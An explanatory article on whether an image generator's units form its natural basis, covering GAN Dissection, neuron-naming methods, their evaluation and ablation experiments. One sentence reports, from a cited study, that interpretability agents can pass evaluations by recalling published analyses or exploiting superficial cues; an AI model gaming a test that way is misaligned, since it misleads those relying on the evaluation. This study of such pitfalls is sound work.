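# Are an image generator's units its natural basis, or only named afterwards?

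## What it would mean for units to be an image generator's natural basis

An image generator is a neural network that turns random numbers into a picture, often guided by a written description. Researchers who record the activity inside such networks have found single components, or units, that become active wherever the picture shows a tree, a door or a sofa, and have named them accordingly. The network may compute in terms of trees and doors, with a unit for each. Or "tree unit" may be a label people add afterwards that would fit some other combination of units just as well. The dispute belongs to mechanistic interpretability, a field that tries to explain what trained networks do by working out what their parts are for. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) ask the general question in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* of how to carve a network "at its joints", a phrase that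 goes back to Plato.

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of generator. A generative adversarial network, or GAN, learns through what Shirvani (2026), in *Image Generation Models*, calls an adversarial game. One network turns a list of random numbers into an image, and a second learns to tell such images from real photographs. Training adjusts the first network until the second can no longer reliably tell them apart. The first network can then make an image alone, in a single pass. A diffusion model learns to reverse a fixed procedure that adds noise to real images until only noise remains. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at each step, which Lai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, describe as a refinement from coarse structure to fine detail. Researchers first named object units in GANs, while many of today's text-to-image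 systems use diffusion.

### Units, directions and bases

Both kinds of network compute in layers, each of which takes numbers from the layer before and passes new numbers on. *GAN Dissection* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2018), the paper that introduced object units in GANs, splits the generator at one layer and writes it as two steps. The early layers turn the random input z into an intermediate result r = h(z), and the later layers turn r into the image x = f(r).

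The intermediate result r is a grid of locations, usually coarser than the image. At each location the layer holds a list of numbers, the activation vector. A unit, which many papers call a neuron or a channel, is one position in that list. Some of the layers that Bau and colleagues examined have 512 units, so the activation vector at each location has 512 numbers. A single unit's values across the grid form a low-resolution map of where it is active. A diffusion model runs the same layers at every denoising step, so its activation vectors also change from step to step.

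A direction is any weighted combination of units. Suppose a layer has only two units, with the values 3 and 4. The direction with weights 0.6 and 0.8 then has the value 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5. A single unit is a direction with one weight of 1 and all others 0. A layer with 512 units has infinitely many directions, of which 512 are single units.

A basis is a set of axes just large enough to specify every activation vector with one number per axis. The unit basis has one axis for each unit. The computer happens to store activations in this basis, but rotating all the axes together would give new coordinates without losing any information. Similarly, a surveyor can align a town map's grid with the compass or with the main street, which changes the houses' coordinates but not their positions or the distances between them.

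This freedom makes the question about units hard. Bau and colleagues point out that the layer must contain the information about every tree in the picture, because the later layers have no other input. They ask how the network encodes that information, not whether it is there. Rotating the axes keeps all the information, so finding "tree" somewhere in a layer doesn't favor the unit axes over any others.

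The literature often uses "feature" for both the content of a representation and its vehicle. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) borrows this distinction from the philosophy of mind. The content is what the representation stands for, such as a tree. The vehicle is the thing inside the system that carries the content, such as a unit or a direction. Two networks can share contents and still use different vehicles.

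### Four claims about a named unit

In the fourth layer of a GAN that makes living rooms, Bau and colleagues found a unit, number 37, whose activity roughly covers the sofas. Someone who calls it the sofa unit, and who thinks of such units as the generator's natural parts, may be making any of four claims:

1. The matching claim: the unit is active where the concept appears in the image.
2. The causal claim: the unit's activity makes the concept appear.
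3. The privilege claim: the unit axes are special for the network itself.
4. The canonical claim: the units are the one correct set of parts.

The claims are increasingly informative about the network, but a later claim does not always imply the earlier ones. The matching and causal claims concern one unit and one concept, while the privilege claim concerns all the axes of a layer and could hold even if nobody managed to name any of them.

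A post hoc label is a name that researchers give a unit after training, based on the images or regions it responds to. Such a label expresses only the matching claim. Sharkey and colleagues treat these descriptions as hypotheses that still need a test, and they regret how often people in the field have taken them for conclusions. "Sofa unit" is a fair summary of where a unit is active, but it misleads readers who take it to mean more than that.

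The causal claim needs more evidence because a unit can be active where an object appears without contributing to it. The unit might receive the same signals as the units that produce the object, while later layers give its output almost no weight. Bau and colleagues ask whether a GAN's variables for doors and trees cause those objects or "merely correlate". Researchers test this by ablation, which means setting a unit or a direction to zero and observing what changes in the image. If trees vanish when one unit is set to zero, that unit matters for trees, but a direction that runs across forty units might matter as much or more.

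The privilege claim concerns the choice of axes rather than a unit's effects. A privileged basis is a set of axes that the architecture or the training treats differently from other directions, whether or not people can interpret them. Interpretability work at the AI company Anthropic popularized the term. One paper from that work, *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), contrasts layers in which something singles out the unit axes, such as a function that acts on each unit separately, with layers in which nothing does. It describes a privileged basis as the minimal condition for asking whether a unit is interpretable. With such a basis there is a reason for concepts to line up with units, but the paper stresses that they often don't.

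Privilege is also different from agreement between networks. A network may depend on its particular axes while a second network, trained on the same data from a different random start, settles on other axes and works equally well. In *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations*, Brown, Vyas and Bansal (2023) found roughly this in image classifiers. Each network depended on its own axes, but training did not have to reach one particular set.

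The most demanding claim is that the units are canonical. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of parts canonical if it is unique (there is no rival set), complete (it leaves out nothing the network represents) and atomic (none of its parts splits into smaller parts). They write that researchers once hoped single neurons would meet this standard.

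Their own example shows how hard the standard is to meet even in a tiny world. Imagine a network that represents objects in three colours and three shapes. One list of parts has six entries: red, green, blue, circle, square and triangle. Another has nine, one for each combination, such as "blue square". Both lists describe every object. The six-part list is more atomic, since "blue square" splits into "blue" and "square", but it needs two active parts per object where the nine-part list needs only one. A sparse autoencoder is a separately trained network that rewrites activation vectors as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Because its training favours descriptions with few active parts, it can learn the less atomic list. Leask and colleagues are not sure that canonical sets exist in real networks at all.

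Williams and colleagues go further and criticise the assumption that a network has a single correct decomposition, which they call the One True Decomposition. A biologist may study an organism, its organs or its cells. None of these levels is the correct one, and which is most useful depends on what the biologist wants to explain or control. Williams and colleagues think the same is true of networks. This is a serious argument against the canonical claim but a much weaker one against the privilege claim, because whether a layer applies some operation to each unit separately is a fact about its design and doesn't depend on what a researcher hopes to explain.

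Asking whether units are a generator's "true basis" can mean asking about the privilege claim or the canonical claim, and the answers may differ. For example, a layer can have privileged axes even if every unit responds to many unrelated things.

Units may also be a natural basis only to a degree. In *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) compared the unit axes of twelve language models with randomly rotated axes. For each unit of one model, they found the best-matching axis in another and measured how well the two agreed on new sentences. The average correlation was 0.27 with the original axes and 0.25 after a random rotation, a small gap that went the same way in every pair of models. The best rotation they could find did much better than the original axes, so they call the original axes partially canonical. By "canonical"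 they mean agreement with a chosen target, such as another model, which is a looser sense than Leask and colleagues use. Their evidence is about language models, but it suggests that an image generator's units could also fall somewhere between natural and arbitrary.

### Units that respond to several things

The most familiar obstacle to reading a network unit by unit is the polysemantic unit, which responds to several unrelated things. Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, give the example of a neuron that activates for pictures of both cats and cars. They discuss several explanations, two of which matter most for whether units are a natural basis.

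In the simpler case, the concept directions are rotated relative to the units. The network may have separate directions for cats and cars, at right angles to each other, but neither runs along a unit, so each unit responds to both. There are still enough dimensions for each concept to have its own, so rotating the axes by the right angle would put one concept on each.

The other explanation is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has units by representing them as overlapping directions. A layer with n units can have at most n directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with n. A network can use these directions too, with some interference between them.

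Elhage and colleagues showed this in very small networks that had to compress five features into two numbers and then recover all five. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones, at right angles, and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 90 percent of the time, the network stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

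This arrangement makes the features interfere with one another. Neighbouring directions in a regular pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so a feature at full strength also registers at cos 72° ≈ 0.31 along each neighbour's direction and at cos 144° ≈ −0.81 along the two more distant ones. The network's last operation sets negative values to zero, which removes the negative interference, and subtracting a small constant first can suppress much of the positive interference. The scheme works as long as the features seldom occur together.

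Superposition is a much bigger problem for the canonical claim than a tilt is. If a layer of 512 units stores thousands of features, neither the unit basis nor any rotation of it has enough axes to give each feature its own.

### Two generators that make the same images

A tilt alone is enough to show why the question cannot be settled from the outside, and we can see this in a generator small enough to work out by hand. Each scene either has a tree (t = 1) or doesn't (t = 0), and either has a door (d = 1) or doesn't (d = 0). Trees and doors are independent and each is present half the time, so each of the four possible scenes has probability one quarter.

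Generator A has two units, whose values are (t, d). Its last step draws a tree if the first unit is 1 and a door if the second unit is 1.

Generator B also has two units, but their values are

u₁ = (t − d)/√2 and u₂ = (t + d)/√2.

These are A's values after a rotation of 45 degrees. The last step of Generator B rotates them back before it draws anything:

tree = (u₁ + u₂)/√2 = t and door = (u₂ − u₁)/√2 = d.

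| Image | Units of Generator A | Units of Generator B |
|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Tree only | (1, 0) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Door only | (0, 1) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| Tree and door | (1, 1) | (0, 1.41) |

The two generators draw the same picture for every choice of t and d, so controlling the input would not help to tell them apart. They also produce the four pictures equally often, so a million samples from each would have the same statistics.

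Brown and colleagues give the general version for a two-layer network that computes only weighted sums, f(x) = W₂W₁x. Inserting any rotation O after the first layer and its inverse before the second changes the units in between but not the output, because W₂O⁻¹OW₁x = W₂W₁x. Generators A and B are the smallest case of this. Real generators do more than compute weighted sums, and how much that affects the result is a separate question.

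Generator A has a tree unit and a door unit. In Generator B, the first unit is positive for a lone tree, negative for a lone door, and zero when the scene has both or neither. The second unit is proportional to the number of objects in the scene. Both of B's units respond to trees and to doors, so they are polysemantic, but there is no superposition because two features share two units and their directions are at right angles.

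One argument that A's units are the right ones is that "tree" and "door" are real concepts, while "tree minus door" is an artificial mixture. Elhage and colleagues have a similar intuition that "cat" and "car" are features, while "cat plus car" and "cat minus car" are mixtures of features, though they admit that a satisfactory definition of a feature is hard to find. Bereska and Gavves define a feature as something that does not break down into simpler independent factors, which would support the argument.

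Tree and door are also a statistically better description of how scenes vary in this small world, though only slightly. B's two units are uncorrelated, like A's, because the average of (t − d)(t + d) = t² − d² is zero. But they are not independent. Whenever B's first unit is 0.71 or −0.71, its second must be 0.71, whereas in Generator A, knowing the value of one unit doesn't help predict the other.

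But that is a fact about the scenes, which someone could establish from a stack of pictures without knowing which generator made them. It concerns what Williams and colleagues call the contents. The question about units concerns the vehicles, which in Generator B lie at 45 degrees to the contents. One has to record the units to find out which of the two generators is at work.

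## Naming units from the images they respond to

Recording 512 units over a thousand images gives half a million activity maps, too many for anyone to look through, so Bau and colleagues had a program name the units of their GANs. They adapted a method that *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) had introduced for networks that classify photographs. Researchers still name units in much the same way, by recording when or where a unit is active and then looking for words that fit those cases and not others.

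### How GAN Dissection chooses a name

The method treats each unit as a crude detector for one kind of object and measures how well the unit's active area coincides with that object in the picture. For a single unit, the steps are:

1. Generate images from random inputs and keep the unit's activity map for each one.
2. Enlarge each map to the size of its image.
3. Mark every pixel where the enlarged map exceeds a threshold. The marked pixels are the unit's mask.
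4. Run a segmentation network on the same images. This is a separate network that assigns pixels to classes such as "sofa" or "ceiling".
5. Measure the overlap between the mask and each class, and keep the class with the most overlap as the unit's name.

The segmentation network could label 336 object classes, 29 parts of large objects and 25 materials. Bau and colleagues added the top, bottom, left and right halves of each object as classes, so a unit could also match the upper half of a person.

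The measure of overlap is intersection over union, or IoU. Let M be the pixels in the unit's mask and S the pixels that the segmentation network assigns to class c. Then

IoU(u, c) = E|M ∩ S| / E|M ∪ S|,

where the bars count pixels and E is the average over generated images. If a mask and a sofa each cover 100 pixels and share 50 of them, the union has 150 pixels and the IoU is 50/150, or 0.33. A perfect match scores 1.

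The result depends on the threshold t, because a low threshold produces a large mask and a high one a small mask. The method chooses t separately for each pair of unit and class, using a separate set of images, so as to maximise

I(M; S) / H(M, S).

Here *I* is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether a pixel is in the mask reduces uncertainty about whether it belongs to the class. *H* is the joint entropy, the total uncertainty about both. The ratio is 0 when mask and class are unrelated and 1 when each fully determines the other. This rule uses the most informative threshold for each candidate name, while *Network Dissection* used a simpler rule that marked the top 0.5 percent of each unit's activations, whatever the class.

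Every unit has a best-matching class, even if the match is poor, so the method also needs a minimum score. Bau and colleagues counted a match only if the IoU exceeded 0.05 and the mask had a pixel accuracy above 0.75. This standard is lenient enough for an unrelated mask to pass. Suppose sofas cover a tenth of all pixels and a mask covers a tenth chosen at random. The two share 1 percent of the pixels and together cover 19 percent, which gives an IoU of 0.053. They also agree on 82 percent of pixels, mostly ones that neither covers. A score just above the cut-off is therefore weak evidence even that a unit matches its class. The counts are more useful for comparing networks, because in the 2017 work changing the cut-off changed how many units qualified but left the ranking of networks stable.

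### What the units of Progressive GANs match

Bau and colleagues applied the method to Progressive GANs, which start training on small images and work up to larger ones. Each GAN generated one type of scene. In layer 3 of a dining-room generator, unit 65 matched tables with an IoU of 0.34. The tables differed in colour, material, shape and viewpoint, so the unit was not simply responding to brown pixels or one outline. In the living-room generator, unit 37 matched sofas with an IoU of 0.29.

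Both units had others like them. In the same dining-room layer, 31 of the 512 units matched tables or parts of tables, and in the living-room layer, 65 of 512 matched sofas. Those 65 might respond to different sorts of sofa, they might largely duplicate one another, or they might each reflect part of a single sofa direction spread over many axes. We can't tell which from the list of names, because all three arrangements would produce many units called "sofa".

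The matches also depended on depth. In a living-room GAN with 14 internal convolutional layers, almost no unit in the first layer matched an object, apart from two that tended to match the ceiling. Layers 4 to 7 had many units that matched objects and their parts. From layer 10 onwards, units mostly matched materials, edges and colours. The first layer already carries the information about the sofas, so the change with depth is in how well that information lines up with single units. Part of the difference may come from the measurement, though, because the earliest maps are too coarse to follow an outline closely.

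The units' names suited the scenes the generators produced. Kitchen generators had units for stoves, cabinets and the legs of tall stools, and a conference-room generator had separate units for people's heads and bodies. As a bedroom generator trained, more of its units came to match objects. Adding a step to the network that rescales the activation vector at each location also raised the number of units that matched a class by 19 percent.

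### What people called the same units

Bau and colleagues then compared the program's names with people's. For each of the 512 units in layer 4 of a living-room GAN, five to nine online workers looked at the images that activated the unit most and described the highlighted patches in one or two words. The researchers counted a human name as consistent if at least half of a unit's labels used the same word.

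| Result | Units |
|---|---|
| Units examined | 512 |
| Consistent human name | 201 |
| Consistent human name and a confident automatic label | 154 |
| Automatic label accepted by most raters | 149 |
| Automatic label identical to the human name | 104 |

Most of the mismatched words were close, such as "ottoman" where people wrote "sofa" or "painting" where they wrote "picture". The raters approved 149 of the 154 labels, about 97 percent, but those 154 units had already passed two filters. The accepted names cover only 29 percent of the layer, and for 311 units the workers could not agree on a word.

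The five rejected labels came from a difference in sampling. People saw the 20 images that activated a unit most, while the program used 1,000 images. In one case, people labeled a unit "sofa" because its strongest responses were mainly to sofas. Over the larger sample, the unit responded mostly to ceilings, so the program labeled it "ceiling". Both labels fit their samples, but neither word alone describes a unit that responds most strongly to sofas and most often to ceilings.

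In another 47 cases, people agreed on a name but the program had no confident label. One of these units consistently marked letterboxing, the white bars at the top and bottom of some pictures, but the segmentation network had no class for such bars. *Network Dissection* acknowledges the same limitation in its own method. A unit that matches an ordinary concept scores badly if the concept is missing from the labelled data.

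The segmentation network can also be wrong. An older type of GAN that made distorted bedrooms appeared to have units for "sky", "ground" and "building", because the segmentation network had learned from real photographs and mislabelled the distorted images. Bau and colleagues removed most of these labels by dropping units whose most activating images were least like real bedrooms on a standard statistical measure. So the names depend on the segmentation network as well as on the generator.

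### The names for Generator B's units

We can run the same calculation on Generator B, whose two units are tilted at 45 degrees to "tree" and "door". It has no pixels, so we count each of the four equally likely scenes as one location and set the threshold at 0.5.

| Scene | Unit 1 | In mask? | Unit 2 | In mask? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty scene | 0 | no | 0 | no |
| Tree only | 0.71 | yes | 0.71 | yes |
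| Door only | −0.71 | no | 0.71 | yes |
| Tree and door | 0 | no | 1.41 | yes |

Two scenes contain a tree, and two contain a door. Unit 1 marks one of the tree scenes and nothing else, so its IoU is 1/2 = 0.5 with "tree" and 0 with "door". Unit 2 marks three scenes, including both scenes with a tree and both with a door, so its IoU with each word is 2/3 ≈ 0.67. The program would label unit 1 "tree" and unit 2 either "tree" or "door", depending on how it breaks ties.

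The choice of 0.5 as the threshold does not bias the result. For unit 1 and trees, the mutual information is 0.31 bits and the joint entropy is 1.5 bits. Their ratio is 0.21, the highest that any threshold gives. The same holds for unit 2. In Generator A, by contrast, the tree unit reaches a ratio of 1 and an IoU of 1.

Both of B's units are far above the 0.05 cut-off for IoU. Each agrees with its label in exactly three scenes out of four, so both just miss the additional requirement of an accuracy above 0.75. They miss it because trees and doors are so common in the toy world. If each appeared in a quarter of the scenes, unit 1 would match "tree" with an IoU of 0.75 and an accuracy of 0.94, and unit 2 would score 0.57 and 0.81. Both would pass, although unit 1 does not respond to any tree that stands beside a door, and unit 2 responds to doors as strongly as to trees.

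The tilt lowers the IoU scores, which is enough to detect it in a toy world where everything else is exact. In a real GAN, a blurry map or a segmentation error also lowers the IoU. We can't tell from the score alone whether the dining-room unit with an IoU of 0.34 is a table detector with rough edges or a mixture of tables and something else.

### From a list of classes to free text

Later methods mainly tried to get rid of the fixed vocabulary. Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022), in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, built a system called MILAN that writes a phrase for each unit. They collected human descriptions of about 20,000 units, including 8,736 from BigGAN, an image generator, and trained a captioning model on them. For a set E of the 15 images that activate a unit most, with the active regions marked, MILAN looks for the description d that maximises

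log p(d | E) − log p(d).

The first term rewards phrases that people would likely use for those regions, and the second penalises phrases they would use for almost any unit. The researchers reduced the penalty's weight because at full strength it produced clumsy English.

MILAN could describe things that no class list contained, such as "splashes of water". It also made mistakes that a fixed list would have prevented. It described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes. On held-out BigGAN units, its descriptions agreed better with people's when its training included other BigGAN units than when it was trained only on recognition networks.

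CLIP-Dissect, which *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used to study recognition networks, names neurons without outlines or human captions. It starts with a list of words and a collection of unlabelled images. CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, rates every word against every image, and each neuron gets the word whose ratings best match its activity across the images. Every neuron gets a word, even if none fits well, so *From Colors to Classes* added a minimum similarity score to remove poor fits.

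By 2026, language models were proposing the names. *LINE* (Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues, 2026) puts one in a loop with a text-to-image generator. The language model is given the words that have activated a neuron so far and suggests a new word, and the image generator makes five pictures of it. The network under study processes these pictures, and the neuron's average activity becomes the word's score. After ten rounds, the language model also tries to summarise the three highest-scoring words. For one neuron, the first words were "pool table" and "dumbbell", and the final name was "weightlifting". On average, the language model's own suggestions beat the starting vocabulary for a quarter of the neurons.

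Unlike GAN Dissection's labelling, this loop tests a name on new pictures, but it still searches for whatever activates the neuron most. Zaigrajew and colleagues note that with a polysemantic neuron, the search may follow one meaning and miss the others, which is the same problem as with "sofa" and "ceiling".

In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) addressed a different error, in which a method names something that merely accompanies the real cause. A neuron that responds to cartons may get the label "cat", because cats often sit in cartons. To avoid this, they paired each strongly activating image with a similar one that left the neuron below its average activity. They then asked a vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text, what the first group had that the second lacked. For 200 units, the model produced 529 different labels out of 600,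 compared with 390 when it saw only the activating images. For most of the models they tested, the labels also matched the neurons' activity more closely.

They used the same contrast to choose among candidate labels, subtracting what the paired images had in common. This corrected one unit's label from "spider" to "spider web". For another unit, it removed too much and changed "elephant" to "elephant tree", because the comparison images showed other animals in the same habitat.

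Free text makes the names more accurate but weakens them as evidence for natural axes, because a richer language can describe more directions well. With a threshold of 0.5, unit 1 of Generator B is active for "a tree without a door" and unit 2 for "a tree or a door", and both descriptions have an IoU of 1. Hernandez and colleagues give a real example with the same structure, a neuron that responds to grass near animals but not to grass alone. It may be a useful feature of scenes or a mixture that happens to have a short English description.

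A larger vocabulary doesn't give each unit its own name either. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) reports that more than 146 of 2,048 neurons in a recognition network were labelled "dog", much like the 65 sofa units.

The newer methods are also hard to carry over to generators. LINE and the contrastive method were tested on recognition networks, which take a picture as input, or on features learned from those networks. A GAN's generator takes random numbers instead, so a researcher can't simply show it a picture of a carton without a cat. *A Survey on Mechanistic Interpretability for Multi-Modal Foundation Models*, published in February 2025, described applying *Network Dissection* to diffusion models as unexplored.

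Two months later, Tinaz, Fabian and Soltanolkotabi (2025) used a very similar method in *Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* to label parts of Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model. They ran tagging, detection and segmentation models on the finished images and checked which outlines overlapped with activity inside the model. The tagging model suggests the words, so they did not need a fixed list of classes. They decided against having a language model summarise the images, partly because its answers can depend on the wording of the request and partly because the cost limits how many images it can examine.

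They named the learned directions of sparse autoencoders rather than the network's own units, and gave each direction a list of words instead of one. One list includes "field", "pasture" and "football field". Some directions were active only in a corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. GAN Dissection could easily name a unit with such a pattern after an object, because in living rooms a unit that is always active along the top of the picture will overlap with ceilings.

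### Testing the descriptions

Researchers had many ways to name a unit and needed to tell good names from bad ones, but many of the usual scores turned out to be unreliable. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. Six images show a dog, a cat, another dog, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron is active for the first three. Recall is the share of active images that fit the name. Precision is the share of images fitting the name that activate the neuron.

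| Name | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Only IoU picks out "pet" as the right name. Recall can't separate it from "animal", which is too broad, and precision can't separate it from "dog" or "cat", which are too narrow.

Oikarinen and colleagues turned this into two sanity checks. They took a correct set of concept labels and either removed half of the positive labels at random or doubled their number by adding random ones. A usable score should fall in both cases. They tested 18 scoring methods on neurons from vision and language models, and five passed: IoU, correlation, cosine similarity, the F1-score and the area under the precision-recall curve. IoU fell for 94 percent of neurons when labels were removed and for almost all when labels were added. Recall never fell when labels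 were added.

This supports GAN Dissection's choice of IoU but weakens the evidence from its human check. Asking people whether a name fits a unit's most activating images amounts to measuring recall. The raters who accepted 149 labels would have had little reason to reject "furniture" for a sofa unit, because they did not see the tables and chairs that left it inactive. Even a score that passes both checks only ranks the available names. For Generator B, IoU correctly ranks "tree" above "door" for unit 1, but "tree" is still a poor description of what that unit does.

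Tests that use generated images have the opposite bias. Pictures of dogs activate a pet neuron as reliably as pictures of pets in general, so the label "dog" can get a perfect score despite being too narrow. Zaigrajew and colleagues relied partly on such a test. With LINE's labels, the neuron was more active for a picture generated from its label than for a control picture about 95 percent of the time, compared with 84 percent for the next-best method. Aware of the objection, they also measured the correlation between labels and activity over a set of real images, and LINE again came first overall.

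People judge neuron names to fit much less well over the full range of activity than on top images alone. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, took 100 random neurons from each of two recognition networks and asked people which images contained the named concept, including images that activated the neuron weakly or not at all. The average correlation between the concept's presence and the neuron's activity ranged from 0.12 to 0.19 across five naming methods, where 1 would be perfect. Raters made mistakes on about 13 percent of images in a pilot, which lowers these figures, but the names still left most of the neurons' behaviour unexplained.

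In that comparison, the two methods that used large language models scored about 0.12 each, no better than simpler methods. The best performer chose a single concept from a fixed list but fitted it to all of a neuron's activity, not just the peaks. Oikarinen and colleagues think the language-model methods produced descriptions that were too specific because they focused on the strongest responses. The comparison did not include LINE, which came later.

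To test automated agents that investigate neurons, researchers often check whether the agents reproduce a published explanation. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can pass by remembering the published analysis or using superficial cues, and that the human explanation may be incomplete.

None of these scores is specific to units. Oikarinen and colleagues' framework applies to any single number that a network computes from its input, including the value of a direction. In Generator B, the tree direction (u₁ + u₂)/√2 has an IoU of 1 with "tree", while the two units have IoUs of 0.5 and 0.67. The calculation is the same in all three cases and does not depend on what the generator's later layers do with the values.

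## Switching named units off and on

To find out which of the named units contribute to the objects they match, Bau and colleagues changed the units' values partway through a GAN and let the later layers finish the picture. They then compared the result with the picture that the GAN normally produces from the same random input. Nothing else differs between the two runs, so any change in the objects, such as trees, must come from the change to the units.

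### Measuring what a set of units causes

The researchers switched units off by ablation, which sets them to zero. They switched units on by insertion, which sets each unit to a fixed high value, its average activity at locations that show the object. Either method can apply to the whole picture or to a single location in the layer's grid.

Let U be a set of units and c a class such as "tree". Let xₐ be the picture after ablation and xᵢ the picture after insertion, and let s_c(x) mark where a segmentation network finds the class in picture x. The average causal effect, or ACE, is

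δ(U → c) = E[s_c(xᵢ)] − E[s_c(xₐ)],

where E averages over pictures and locations. Bau and colleagues divide this by the class's usual frequency so that they can compare rare objects with common ones. Suppose trees normally cover 20 percent of the pixels, and cover 30 percent after insertion and 5 percent after ablation. The effect is then 25 percentage points, or 1.25 times the usual amount.

Objects tended to depend on more than one unit, so the researchers had to look for sets. There are more than 10³⁵ ways to pick 20 units out of 512, far too many to try. Instead, they gave every unit a weight α between 0 and 1 and intervened partially:

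ablation: r becomes (1 − α) ⊙ r

insertion: r becomes α ⊙ k + (1 − α) ⊙ r

The symbol ⊙ means that each unit is multiplied by its own weight. A weight of 0 leaves the unit alone, and a weight of 1 replaces its value completely. The weights start out proportional to each unit's IoU with the class, and gradient descent then adjusts them to minimise

−δ(α → c) + λ‖α‖₂.

The first term rewards a large causal effect, and the second penalises large weights, which makes the search less likely to use every unit a little. After the search, Bau and colleagues kept the 20 largest weights and set the rest to zero.

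In a GAN that makes pictures of churches, switching off the units ranked highest by these weights removed more trees than switching off those ranked highest by IoU. So the units that match trees best are not always the ones that contribute most to them. But the search only changes how much of each unit to replace, so it can show which units matter for trees but not whether a direction not aligned with any single unit matters more.

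### Removing people and adding doors

In a GAN that makes conference rooms, ablating 20 of the 512 units in a layer removed most of the people. Ablating other sets of 20 did the same for curtains and windows. Tables and chairs became smaller and sparser but rarely disappeared.

Bau and colleagues suggest that an object is hard to remove when it is a fixed part of the scene, as chairs are in a conference room. Windows fit this idea, since they were easy to remove from conference rooms but as hard to remove from bedrooms as tables were from conference rooms. In some scenes, windows only shrank or turned into similar objects, such as paintings. However, the same pattern would appear if the GAN used more than 20 units to produce chairs, and we can't distinguish these explanations while every set has 20 units.

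To insert a door, Bau and colleagues set 20 door units to their typical door values at one location in a church scene. On a building, this usually produced a door whose size, angle and material suited the wall, particularly where there was already a window or brickwork, but in the sky or on a tree it produced no door. They followed the change through the later layers and found a larger effect near buildings than near trees and sky. The 20 units contribute to doors, but whether a door appears also depends on what the rest of the layer contains.

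Some units were associated with visible artifacts instead of objects. The researchers identified 20 of them in about ten minutes by looking at the ten images that activated each unit most. Ablating these units lowered the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), a statistical distance between generated and real images, from 43.16 to 27.14, where lower is better. Ablating 20 random units left it at 43.17. Online raters found the repaired images more realistic than the originals 72.4 percent of the time, compared with 49.9 percent for the random ablation. The FID figures come from images that activated the artifact units strongly, so the improvement over all of the GAN's output would be smaller.

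In a follow-up paper, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues ablated the 20 units that best matched trees in one layer of a church generator. This reduced tree pixels by 53.3 percent over 10,000 images. The buildings stayed, and walls and windows that the trees had hidden became visible. Although almost half of the tree pixels remained, this is good evidence that the units contribute to trees and that the GAN computes more of the scene than it finally shows.

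The 2020 paper also examined one unit, number 314 in a kitchen generator, which matched parts of windows. Its peak activity predicted with 78.2 percent accuracy whether a picture would contain a large window. But some pictures had large windows even though the unit was inactive, which suggests that other units can produce windows too.

In the same paper, Bau and colleagues tested a scene classifier by removing its most important units and, separately, by keeping only those units. The full network told ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4 percent accuracy, where guessing scores 50 percent. Accuracy fell to 53.5 percent without the 20 most important of the 512 units in the last convolutional layer, but was still 77.7 percent with only those 20. The 20 units were thus nearly sufficient as well as necessary for that task. Keeping only a few units is hard to try on a generator, because a tree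 in a church scene needs a scene around it.

### From causing trees to being the tree variable

These results don't show that the GAN stores "tree" in its tree units, because both interventions would also work if "tree" were a single direction weighted towards those 20 units. Insertion sets the 20 units to a fixed pattern of values, and such a pattern is a direction. Ablation removes everything in those 20 dimensions, whether the information about trees fills all of them or lies along a single line at an angle to the units' axes.

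Researchers can ablate a direction just as well as a unit. If v is a direction of length 1, the value of the activation vector r along it is v·r, the weighted sum of the units. Subtracting that much of v leaves nothing along the direction:

r becomes r − (v·r)v.

Ordinary ablation is the special case in which v is a single unit.

Generators A and B show how much the choice matters. Generator A has one unit for trees and one for doors, and Generator B has the same values rotated by 45 degrees. We assume the last step draws each object in proportion to its value, so a value of 0.5 gives half the usual number of pixels and a negative value gives none.

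In Generator A, ablating unit 1 removes every tree and leaves every door.

Suppose we ablate unit 2 in Generator B. A lone tree has the units (0.71, 0.71), which become (0.71, 0). The tree value is then 0.71/√2 = 0.5, so half of the tree remains. A scene with a tree and a door has the units (0, 1.41), which become (0, 0), so both objects vanish. On average, scenes with trees keep a quarter of their tree pixels. The calculation for doors is the same.

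Next, we ablate Generator B's tree direction, v = (1, 1)/√2. The unit values for a lone tree change from (0.71, 0.71) to (0, 0), the values for an empty scene. Those for a tree with a door change from (0, 1.41) to (−0.71, 0.71), the values for a lone door.

| Ablated | Tree pixels lost in tree scenes | Door pixels lost in door scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Generator A, unit 1 | 100% | 0% |
| Generator B, unit 1 | 25% | 25% |
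| Generator B, unit 2 | 75% | 75% |
| Generator B, direction (1, 1)/√2 | 100% | 0% |

Switching off unit 2 reduces trees by 75 percent, compared with 53.3 percent in the real church generator. Someone who measured only trees could easily conclude that unit 2 is a tree unit, although it matters just as much for doors. A causal test therefore has to measure side effects on other concepts. Bau and colleagues partly did this by showing that buildings remained when trees disappeared.

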